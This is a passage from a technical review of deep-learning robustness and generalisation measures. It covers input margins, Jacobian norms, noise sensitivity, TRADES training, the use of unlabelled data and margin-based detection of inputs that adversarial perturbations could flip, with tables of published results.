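*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) connects this theory to the Jacobian through a lower bound on each training example's input margin. The bound is the example's output margin divided by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near that example. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. The printed formula multiplies the output margin by √2 when it should divide by √2, so the bound it gives is twice as large as it should be. For a network with outputs x and −x, the formula gives 2x, but the outputs are equal at a distance of x. The error changes only a constant in what follows.

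They then assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, where k may be much smaller than the number of pixels. If every training example is correctly classified with an input margin of at least γ, the main term of the bound on the gap is proportional to

1 / √(γᵏ n).

The network's depth and width don't appear in this bound, whereas an earlier bound doubled with every layer. But this term grows rapidly as the margin γ shrinks. With k = 20, halving γ multiplies the term by 1,024, and offsetting that would take about a million times as many training examples.

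The theorem needs labels to compute margins from the correct class, and it uses the worst slope around each training point. An operator with unlabelled data would instead measure an average slope at new points. The theory makes a link between slope and generalisation plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether the average slope ranks real networks correctly.

### The Jacobian norm in fully connected networks

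In the largest such experiment, Novak and colleagues averaged the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities over unlabelled test images. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen settings. Each network had 2 to 65 layers, up to 65,536 units per layer, one of five activation functions and one of five optimisers. For the main comparison they kept 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks with 100% training accuracy and 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks with at least 99.9%. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and a smaller experiment on four datasets gave the same result. They plot the relation but report no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to compare with the τ values for adversarial robustness.

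Training loss did not predict how well the networks in this comparison generalised. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse. Size also predicted it poorly, since the best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. In each comparison below, the change that reduced the gap also reduced the Jacobian norm.

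| Setting changed | Smaller gap and smaller Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| Labels | True labels instead of random ones |
| Data augmentation | Shifted and flipped training images instead of the originals only |
| Activation function | ReLU instead of a function that levels off on both sides |
| Optimisation | Small batches of images instead of the full training set at each step |

The comparison between random and correct labels is the most persuasive. A large network can memorise random labels with 100% training accuracy, but it does no better than chance on new images. The Jacobian norm, which is computed without labels, distinguished these networks from ones trained on correct labels. The comparison of batch sizes is weaker evidence, because the full-batch networks also used a different optimiser, L-BFGS. Few networks trained with augmentation reached 100% accuracy on the original training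 images, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement for the augmentation comparison and checked that augmentation had raised test accuracy.

Their count of boundaries between linear regions predicted accuracy on new data less well. Across optimisers, its relationship to accuracy was either reversed or unclear, and it couldn't be used to compare networks of different sizes because larger networks have more boundaries to cross.

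The slope of a network's output depends heavily on where it is measured. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and followed its output around an ellipse through three training digits. The slope, measured by the Jacobian norm, fell sharply near each digit but stayed about the same along randomly placed ellipses. Part of this drop is expected, because training makes a network confident on its training images and the softmax function is nearly flat where confidence is high. But the density of boundaries between linear regions, which softmax does not affect, also fell near the digits, so the network itself had become smoother around the data. A slope averaged over the whole input space would miss this.

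The Jacobian norm is a less reliable guide for individual test images. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The two-class case shows why. The norm there equals √2·p(1 − p) times the slope of the gap between the logits, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 both when p is 99% and when p is 1%, so for the same slope, a confident mistake has the same norm as an equally confident correct answer.

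The same formula suggests that the Jacobian norm predicts the gap partly because it reflects confidence. In their analysis of individual images, Novak and colleagues assume that the slopes of the logits vary little from image to image. To the extent that this is true, differences in the norm between images within a network mostly reflect confidence, and a network's average norm reflects both confidence and slope. That may be why the norm computed on the logits, which leaves confidence out, was the weaker predictor. Average confidence on unlabelled images might have predicted the gap nearly as well with much less computation, but Novak and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

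### Output sensitivity in convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) extended the idea to convolutional networks in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each test image, averaged the resulting changes over all the logits, and computed the variance of this average over images and noise. This variance, S, can be computed without labels or gradients. Across several well-known architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of S and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

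Forouzesh and colleagues explain the relation through the part of the expected error that arises because the same architecture gives different predictions each time it is trained. If the weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero, each layer amplifies an image and the noise in it by the same factor. S is then proportional to the variance of the output over different draws of the weights. When the training loss is close to zero, they neglect the other sources of error and get a test loss proportional to √S. They call the approximations crude, and the weights are certainly not independent after training.

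The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained most of the networks on only 1,000 images so that reaching zero training loss would take little compute. When they trained two families of standard networks to accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation between S and the test loss fell to 0.65. The Jacobian norm still correlated less well with the test loss, at 0.41 when computed on the logits and 0.12 on the probabilities, and it took more than ten times as long to compute as S.

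For networks with standard normal initial weights and no regularisation, S measured before training also predicted the final test loss. An untrained network has learnt nothing about the images, so this correlation must come from the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. Forouzesh and colleagues note that the comparison no longer works with the usual initialisation methods, which keep the initial sensitivity the same at every width.

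S is also oddly defined for a stability measure, because it averages the changes over the logits first and so measures only the movement that all the logits share, which can't change a prediction. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would reduce S to zero without changing the classifier's behaviour. S can work only if the shared movement happens to be typical of how the individual logits move.

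Most importantly, S was used to predict test loss, not accuracy. For small networks trained on part of MNIST, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss but −0.76 with the error rate, so more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After Forouzesh and colleagues rescaled each network's logits to make its confidence match its accuracy, the correlation with the error rate was 0.09. Choosing the network with the lowest S to minimize errors would therefore have worked badly before the rescaling and no better than choosing at random after it.

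This also helps explain why the two studies disagree about whether to apply the softmax function. Novak and colleagues got better predictions from probabilities, and Forouzesh and colleagues from logits. Novak and colleagues were mainly predicting a gap in accuracy, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues were predicting a loss, which does.

### A competition to predict generalisation

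Researchers who propose a measure usually choose the networks they test it on. A competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, limited that choice. For *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) prepared eight sets of convolutional networks trained on six image datasets. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its labelled training data and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. Two sets were public, two were hidden but gave entrants their scores during development, and four stayed private until the end. The networks made almost no errors on their training data, so ranking them by their gap was essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out.

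The organisers didn't score entries by Kendall's τ, because a measure that recovers only a network's depth can have a high τ, yet it can't help anyone choose between networks of equal depth. They used conditional mutual information instead, which works as follows:

- For every pair of networks, record which has the larger gap and which has the larger value of the measure.
- Calculate how much the second fact reduces uncertainty about the first, as a share of the total uncertainty.
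- Do this within groups of networks that share certain training choices, such as depth and learning rate, and combine the groups.
- Repeat for different selections of choices and keep the lowest result.

The final score is the average over the sets of networks, multiplied by 100. Scores look low on this scale. If each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure with a τ of 0.5 scores 19, and one that orders 69% of pairs correctly scores about 11.

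The score ignores direction, so a measure that ordered every pair wrongly would score 100. In *explain the baseline behavior*, a thread on the competition's forum, the entrant charlesmartin14 (2020) found that training accuracy scored 7.6 on the public sets, more than the organisers' baseline measure, although most of its rank correlations with test accuracy were negative. An organiser confirmed in reply that the score counts only information, not the direction of the relationship. That may be reasonable for a scientific question, but an operator has to know whether a high or low value is better.

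The second-placed entry, described in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), was a stability measure. It altered training images by flipping, cropping or recolouring them, erasing part of them, or keeping only their edges. If the network gave the altered image a different class from the original, it received a penalty, which was large for a mild alteration and small for a drastic one. If the class stayed the same, the penalty was the change in that class's probability.

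*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) describes the entry that came fifth. The entry adds noise to each layer's activations, in proportion to their size, and measures the relative change at the next layer. It then takes a geometric mean over the layers and averages over the training images. Morwani et al. also tried noise at the input, a first-order estimate of the input margin, and a margin defined as the smallest combination of perturbations, spread over all the layers, that causes an error.

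| Measure | Formula uses labels | Public sets | Development sets | Private sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to augmentation | No | 41.8 | Not reported | 10.6 |
| Response to noise between layers | No | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Response of the output to noise at the input | No | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Input margin, first-order estimate | Yes | 1.9 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Margin over all layers | Yes | 12.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

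The augmentation measure did best on the private sets, but its score there was a quarter of its public score. This corresponds to a drop from about 86% of pairs in the right order to about 69%. Aithal and colleagues had set the size of each penalty by trial and error, with access to the labelled results of the public networks, so the penalties probably fitted those networks too closely.

The ranking of the measures that Morwani and colleagues tried changed from one group of sets to the next. Scores also varied within the private sets. Noise between layers scored between 7.8 and 9.6 on three of them but only 0.67 on the fourth, which contained networks for classifying pictures of clothing. A score of 0.67 corresponds to putting about 55% of pairs in the right order. Noise at the input had its best private result, 5.8, on the same clothing networks, but scored 0.07 on networks for pictures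 of flowers, which is close to chance.

The formulas for the three stability measures in the table don't use labels, although every entrant had them. The margins do use labels, but this hardly matters because the networks fit the training data almost perfectly. All these scores were computed on training images, which is a more serious limitation for an operator, since someone who downloads a network may not have those images. The competition didn't test whether new, unlabelled images would work as well.

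### Margins in the directions that the data use

It is surprising that input margins do poorly, since Xu and Mannor's theory suggests that they should matter most. *Input margins can predict generalization too* offers an explanation and a remedy. The nearest point in another class often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. New images differ from the training images in other ways, so the distance to that point then indicates little about them.

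A classifier's input margin can change without affecting its accuracy on new data. Suppose a linear classifier has score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and x₂ has the same value in all the data. At an input where the score is 1, the input margin is 1/5 = 0.2, or 1/3 if only x₁ can change. Raising the second weight from 4 to 40 and adjusting b to keep the score of every real input the same leaves both the accuracy on new data and the margin along x₁ unchanged, but reduces the unrestricted margin to about 0.025.

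The proposed measure, the constrained margin, therefore restricts the search for the boundary to the principal components of the training data, the directions in which the images vary most. Finding them requires images but no labels. On the competition's networks, constrained margins generally outperformed other margin measures, including those computed at hidden layers. Unrestricted input margins did not reliably predict generalisation.

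Constraining the margin makes it less suitable for predicting adversarial vulnerability. An attacker can change x₂, and in the second version of the example a perturbation of 0.025 is enough to change the predicted class. The constrained margin predicts accuracy better because it ignores this kind of weakness. A network could therefore have large constrained margins, classify new images well and still be easy to attack, so no single margin is likely to be the best predictor of both accuracy and vulnerability.

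### Accuracy on shifted data

Xu and Mannor's bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is often untrue in practice. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) tested a stability measure on data from different distributions in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. For each unlabelled test input, they generated transformed copies, such as altered images or sentences with some words replaced. The input's neighbourhood invariance is the largest share of copies that the classifier assigns to the same class, and they averaged this over the test inputs. For example, if the classifier labels 8 of 10 copies of a photograph "dog" and 2 "cat", the photograph's neighbourhood invariance is 0.8.

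This measure correlated strongly with actual accuracy in tests of more than 4,600 models on over 100 combinations of training source and test source. The tasks were image classification, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Of all the evidence on accuracy, this comes closest to an operator's situation, because the measure uses the unlabelled inputs that the model will face and needs neither gradients nor training data.

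The measure still depends on a good choice of transformations. A transformation that changes the correct class, such as turning a 6 upside down, penalises a model for correctly changing its prediction. The measure also can't detect a mistake that a model repeats on every transformed copy. If a new hospital's scanner adds a mark that the model takes for a sign of disease, every transformed copy of the scan may keep the mark and receive the same wrong diagnosis.

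### Are any of the measures reliable everywhere?

A measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a measure which explains generalisation should work in every setting, not just most. For each kind of change to the training, such as a change in network width or the amount of data, they looked at how often each measure ranked two networks in the wrong order. When judged by its worst result instead of its average, no measure did better than chance.

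The measures they tested came mainly from theoretical bounds and are built from the sizes of the weights, the distance the weights moved during training, the margins on training data, and the effect of perturbing the weights. So the result is not direct evidence about perturbed inputs. But the standard they propose applies to any measure, and the competition's scores show that measures of input stability don't meet it either. The input-noise measure was practically uninformative about the networks that classify pictures of flowers, and Forouzesh and colleagues' measure had the wrong sign for errors on MNIST.

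In *Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025) show that small changes to training, such as a different learning rate or a variant of the same optimiser, can greatly alter a measure while hardly affecting the network's performance. Such a change can even determine whether the path norm rises or falls with more training data. They also criticise a measure based on the weights' distance from the origin, which is less sensitive to training settings but does not reflect that some datasets are harder to learn than others.

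Part of the first criticism applies only to measures based on weights. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the weights of the next layer by 10. This changes the sum of the squared weights, but the network still computes the same function. Measures that depend only on inputs and outputs, including the Jacobian norm, noise stability and neighbourhood invariance, therefore stay the same. Stability to noise added between layers is a partial exception, since it depends on how the network computes its output.

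Input-stability measures can still change when the function changes but accuracy does not. For example, further training after a network has fitted its data can enlarge the logits, which changes the Jacobian norm and S, while leaving nearly every prediction the same. Measures that only count changes of class avoid this problem, but they can still change if the decision boundary moves where there are no data, as the example with the weight of 40 shows.

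The second criticism, about the difficulty of the data, can fairly be applied to any measure. The Jacobian norm does respond to difficulty in an extreme case, rising when random labels replace true ones. There is little evidence on smaller differences in difficulty. Forouzesh and colleagues varied the number of training images for some of their networks. The predicted relation between S and the loss held poorly for ResNets trained on 1,000 images and became closer with more data.

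## Experiments that train networks to be stable

A correlation across finished networks can't show that stability makes a network robust or accurate, because something else in the training may have produced both. A better test is to add a label-free measure to the training loss and change only its weight. If robust accuracy under strong attacks rises with the weight, then making networks stable in this way makes them robust. The result may not carry over to other methods, because some ways of improving a measure don't make a network more robust. When Liang and Huang used penalties to shrink the norms of the layers, for instance, strong penalties lowered robust accuracy.

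### The losses and where labels enter

In the table, L is the ordinary loss, y the label, p the vector of class probabilities, J its Jacobian, D a divergence between two outputs, and x′ a point in the ε-ball around x. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

| Method | Loss for one input | Where the label enters |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | L(x, y) + β‖J(x)‖² | First term |
| Loss-gradient penalty | L(x, y) + β‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖² | Both terms |
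| Stability training with noise | L(x, y) + β·D(p(x), p(x + noise)) | First term |
| Virtual adversarial training | L(x, y) + β·max D(p(x), p(x′)), in an l2 ball | First term |
| TRADES | L(x, y) + β·max D(p(x), p(x′)), usually in an l∞ ball | First term |
| Standard adversarial training | max L(x′, y) | The only term |

A Jacobian penalty lowers average sensitivity directly, but computing the whole matrix for every training image is slow. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt by Gu and Rigazio, who replaced the full penalty with a sum of norms for successive layers. Their version did not reduce test error much, possibly because the approximation was too crude. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the training inputs has a similar effect to penalising derivatives.

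Virtual adversarial training, which the same group had proposed in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), penalises the most damaging small perturbation instead of the average one. The gradient of the divergence is zero at x, so to find that perturbation, Miyato and colleagues approximate the divergence caused by a perturbation r as ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The most sensitive direction is then the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

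Computing H would be slow, so the method uses a faster calculation that only multiplies H by a vector. It draws a random unit vector d, takes the gradient of the divergence at a tiny step ξd from x, and divides by ξ, which gives approximately Hd. Multiplying by H scales each component of d along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the result points closer to the most sensitive direction. For example, if the only non-zero eigenvalues of H were 9 and 1, and d lay midway between their eigenvectors, one multiplication would bring it within about 6 degrees of the most sensitive direction. Repeating the multiplication improves the approximation, but Miyato and colleagues found that one was enough for their purposes. With one multiplication, training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

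For very small perturbations, the matrix H also gives an exact comparison between average-case and worst-case penalties. Random perturbations of a fixed length penalise the sum of its eigenvalues, while the worst perturbation penalises only the largest. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because the ten probabilities must add up to one. In 3,072 dimensions, the average divergence from random perturbations is therefore at most 9/3,072, or about 1/341, of the worst-case divergence at the same length. A noise penalty needs a weight hundreds of times as large to have a comparable effect, but with a suitable weight the two penalties differ by at most a factor of nine. For perturbations as large as an attacker's, the approximation may fail, and a search can find steep regions that can't be detected from the derivatives at x.

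Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on new data, and training with either random or virtual adversarial perturbations helped. When they used all the CIFAR-10 labels, random perturbations reduced test error from 6.67% to 6.30%, and virtual adversarial ones reduced it to 5.81%. When they used only 4,000 labels and left the remaining training images unlabelled, a smaller network had a test error of 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that stability can improve accuracy, but they don't show how well a stability score would rank networks trained in other ways.

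### Raising the penalty in TRADES

TRADES has almost the same loss as virtual adversarial training but uses a longer search, usually ten steps of PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derive it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting robust error into two parts: ordinary errors, and correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. This is the correct-and-stable identity expressed in errors. Counting the second part exactly requires labels, because it includes only correctly classified inputs. Counting every input near the boundary requires no labels and gives a total at least as large. TRADES minimises the ordinary loss together with a smooth upper bound on this label-free count.

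Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows results for five of those values. The last column is robust accuracy divided by accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack.

| β | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
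| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 47% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 51% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 62% |

Accuracy fell as β increased, so the networks must have become more robust by being more stable on the images they classified correctly, rather than by making fewer ordinary mistakes. For a wider network with β = 6, robust accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. AutoAttack lowered the figure for a TRADES network of this size to 53.08%, according to leaderboard results reproduced by Wu and colleagues. Because most of the robustness withstands stronger attacks, these results are good evidence that lowering worst-case output divergence causes robustness, at least with this kind of training.

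### Average-case penalties under attack

Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with other penalties under 20-step PGD at an l∞ size of 0.031, about 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
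| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The comparison is limited because the loss-gradient penalty may have been too weak to change much. An ordinarily trained network in the same paper had 95.29% accuracy, almost the same as the network trained with that penalty. A fairer test would increase the weight of each penalty until it lowered accuracy as much as TRADES did. The result for noise is easier to believe, because Sutton and colleagues' noise training also failed, and in *PRBench* (2025) AutoAttack succeeded against a noise-trained ResNet-18 on every image.

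Training can also reduce a penalty on derivatives without increasing the distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is the probability of the wrong class times the slope of the gap between the logits. On training images that a network already classifies correctly, it can shrink this gradient just by becoming more confident. The Jacobian norm of the probabilities has the same problem, as the rescaled linear classifier illustrated. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits would prevent this, but the network could then reduce the penalty by shrinking all its logits, and only the ordinary loss would counteract that.

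Noise penalties do improve robustness for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) compared training the network to give noisy copies the correct label with penalising the divergence between its outputs on the clean image and on noisy copies. The divergence penalty lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points. An average-case penalty can therefore improve worst-case robustness if the prediction comes from the vote rather than from a single network output.

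Among worst-case penalties, whether the penalty uses labels seems to matter less. Part of TRADES's lead over standard adversarial training came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the weights change during training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with a better schedule, standard adversarial training reached 52.93% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 57.11% for TRADES. Wu and colleagues added an adjustable penalty on the increase in the labelled loss to standard adversarial training. After tuning the penalty weights, they reached 55.78% with this penalty and 56.43% with TRADES on their widest network.

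### Adding unlabelled images

The stability term needs no labels, so researchers can compute it on unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues tested two ways of using such images. The first penalises the worst-case divergence from the network's own output, as TRADES does. The second trains another network on the labelled images, uses it to predict a class for each unlabelled image, and treats these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as the correct labels in adversarial training. Pseudo-labels bring in what the other network learnt from labels, so training with them is not a pure test of stability.

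For CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels and added 32,000 unlabelled images. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they kept 1,000 labels and added 60,000 unlabelled images. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The figures for the stability loss alone come from the improvements they report over the best network trained without the extra images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
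|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Extra images, stability loss alone | about 45.4% | about 82.9% |
| Extra images, stability loss and pseudo-labels | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Extra images with their true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The stability loss alone recovered about 56% of the benefit of true labels on CIFAR-10 and 84% on SVHN. Combined with pseudo-labels, it recovered 94% and 91%, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract. Miyato and colleagues had found that extra search steps brought no substantial gain in ordinary accuracy, but a short search was not enough for robustness. When Uesato and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training to l∞ perturbations, its single search step gave 6.4 points less robust accuracy than ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points less on SVHN.

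Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images and added 500,000 unlabelled ones from the web. They used similar networks for the three runs below and attacked them with PGD.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, stopped early | 84.5% | 54.1% | 64% |
| Extra images, stability loss alone | 83.2% | 56.5% | 68% |
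| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% | 70% |

As intended, the stability loss increased the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack, although accuracy fell slightly. Pseudo-labels raised that share by only about two more points, but they raised accuracy by 6.5 points. If only accuracy had risen, robust accuracy would have been about 60.9%, so higher accuracy accounts for roughly three quarters of the pseudo-labels' advantage. The network that supplied the pseudo-labels was 96.0% accurate, far more than any of the robust networks. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with true labels, so pseudo-labels gave 96% of the benefit of true labels.

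Pseudo-labels can help even when many of them are wrong. Uesato and colleagues deliberately trained worse labelling networks, with error rates between 7% and 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points above the best result without unlabelled images. They argue that the extra images mainly improve stability, since even a wrong pseudo-label trains the network to give one class to the whole ball around an image.

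Both papers prove a related result in a simple model, where two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ in d dimensions. In Carmon and colleagues' version, n₀ labelled examples are enough to classify at least two thirds of new points correctly on average. A robust classifier needs roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples, but the additional ones can be unlabelled. A rough classifier trained on the n₀ labelled examples guesses the class of every unlabelled point. The method then reverses the sign of the points guessed to be in the negative class and averages all the points. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the average is about μ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the number of points grows. Wrong guesses shorten this vector but hardly change its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction. The proof therefore explains why imperfect pseudo-labels can work, but it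 does not explain why a stability loss would work without pseudo-labels.

### Wider networks

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks of three widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy, robust accuracy and perturbation stability. The table gives their results for β = 6. The last two columns can be calculated from the other three, because a stable image is either classified correctly, which makes it robust, or misclassified.

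| Relative width | Accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Stable share of correct images | Stable share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 63% | 91% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 64% | 89% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 64% | 87% |

With the same penalty, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. Wu and colleagues conclude that width makes networks more sensitive to perturbations. The last two columns suggest another explanation, since stability on correctly classified images did not fall. The narrow network made more mistakes, and nine tenths of them counted as stable, which raised its overall stability. The attack may have contributed to the number of mistakes that counted as stable. Standard PGD moves an image away from its correct class, so it is not aimed at changing the prediction when the network already misclassifies the image.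 An operator without labels would instead move images away from the predicted class and might find many of the mistakes unstable.

As further evidence for their conclusion, Wu and colleagues found that the penalty term and an estimate of the loss's local Lipschitz constant were both larger in wider networks. They also prove an upper bound on the loss gradient that grows with the square root of the width, but this doesn't show that the gradient itself grows. For networks whose weights change little during training, *Robustness in deep learning* derives a bound on average sensitivity that rises with width and then falls.

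A larger penalty corrected the problem. The best β was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest, whose robust accuracy rose from 54.18% to 56.43%. For the narrowest network, raising β from 9 to 21 increased stability from 71.92% to 75.17% but reduced accuracy from 73.78% to 68.95% and robust accuracy from 48.01% to 46.26%.

Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing among these networks. Wu and colleagues trained 18 combinations of width and β with TRADES, and the most stable network had the lowest robust accuracy. Across all 18, Kendall's τ between stability and robust accuracy is −0.19, so ranking the networks by stability is slightly worse than ranking them at random. Stability also fell during training while accuracy rose, so the most stable version from a training run would be one that had barely been trained. Late in training, however, a fall in stability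 was informative. Robust accuracy on new images declined, and Wu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to stability, not to ordinary accuracy.

### Measuring stability after training for it

A stability measure that is a good training target can become a poor measure of robustness, because training may improve it without making the network robust. In an extreme case, Uesato and colleagues let training adjust both outputs in the divergence on unlabelled images, and their networks learnt to give those images equal probabilities for every class. This brought the divergence close to zero but left test accuracy close to chance. Holding the output on the clean image fixed as a target, or adding pseudo-labels, prevented this. Carmon and colleagues adjusted both outputs without this happening, so the collapse also depends on other details of the training. To discourage equal probabilities,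 they also tried a term that rewards confident predictions, but at its highest weight it reduced accuracy to 19.1%.

Training can also make a network resist one attack without making it equally resistant to stronger ones. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images, using both pseudo-labels and the stability loss, and compared the result with a TRADES network of the same architecture. The new network's accuracy was 5.07 points higher under a 20-step attack, but only 0.77 points higher under a much stronger attack that tried each wrong class separately with 200 steps and 20 random starts. The gain from unlabelled images can survive strong attacks, since Carmon and colleagues' network with pseudo-labels had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, about six points more than TRADES without extra images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes cases where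 TRADES networks look more robust than they are. An output divergence computed with the same short search used in training can't rule out such overestimation.

Some of Kim and colleagues' networks withstood the attack on every training image but were much less robust on new images. An operator should therefore measure stability on new unlabelled images and use a stronger search than the one used in training.

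Researchers can also modify a network after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, replaced small inputs to certain layers with zero. They chose the thresholds by passing training images through the network once, without labels or gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.67% to 44.00% on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute the gain to a lower "empirical Lipschitz constant", the largest ratio of a layer's output size to its input size on observed data. That ratio does not directly measure how much the output changes between neighbouring inputs. Their thresholding function also jumps from zero to the threshold value, so the modified layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The improvement may be real, but it is weak evidence that a smaller slope caused it.

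Training a network for large certified radii, as with LipNeXt (2026), doesn't make the radii unreliable, because they are proved and don't depend on a search for adversarial examples. The radii still don't show whether the predictions are correct.

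## Can the measures find the vulnerable inputs?

After choosing a network, an operator still has to work out which of its predictions an attacker could change. This should be easier for a stability measure than ranking networks, because every input passes through the same architecture and the outputs share a scale. Dividing the margins by a global bound on the slope also leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

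However, perturbations of the same size can move the logits farther for some inputs than for others, so vulnerability depends on the nearby slope as well as the margin. With two classes, an input with a margin of 1 and a constant slope of 5 is 0.2 from the boundary, while an input with a margin of 2 and a constant slope of 20 is only 0.1 away.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as their input margins. Write d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin. Then for every two inputs,

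d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs with a logit-margin threshold. If an attacker can make perturbations up to size ε, the vulnerable inputs are those with an input margin of at most ε. The threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the decision boundary. In a margin-consistent network, every vulnerable input has a logit margin at or below this threshold, and every other input has a logit margin above it.

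If the network is not margin-consistent, some input A is farther from the boundary than another input B, but A's logit margin is no larger than B's. If ε equals B's input margin, B is vulnerable and A is not, but any threshold that flags B also flags A.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two orders agree. They tested 47 networks trained for robustness, most of them from RobustBench, and estimated input margins with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. The table also gives two detection scores. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so random guessing would give 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of robust inputs flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

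| Networks | Perturbation size | τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 for CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% |
| 2 others for CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 67% and 83% | 83% for both |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% |
| 10 for CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96% to 99% | 6% to 22% |
| 5 for ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91% to 96% | 25% to 36% |

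These correlations are much stronger than those Kim and colleagues found for output divergence and the local Lipschitz constant when ranking networks, and computing the logit margin takes only one forward pass. The agreement does not depend on how robust the network is. One CIFAR-100 network with 19% robust accuracy had a τ of 0.83, while the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 68%, had a τ of 0.73.

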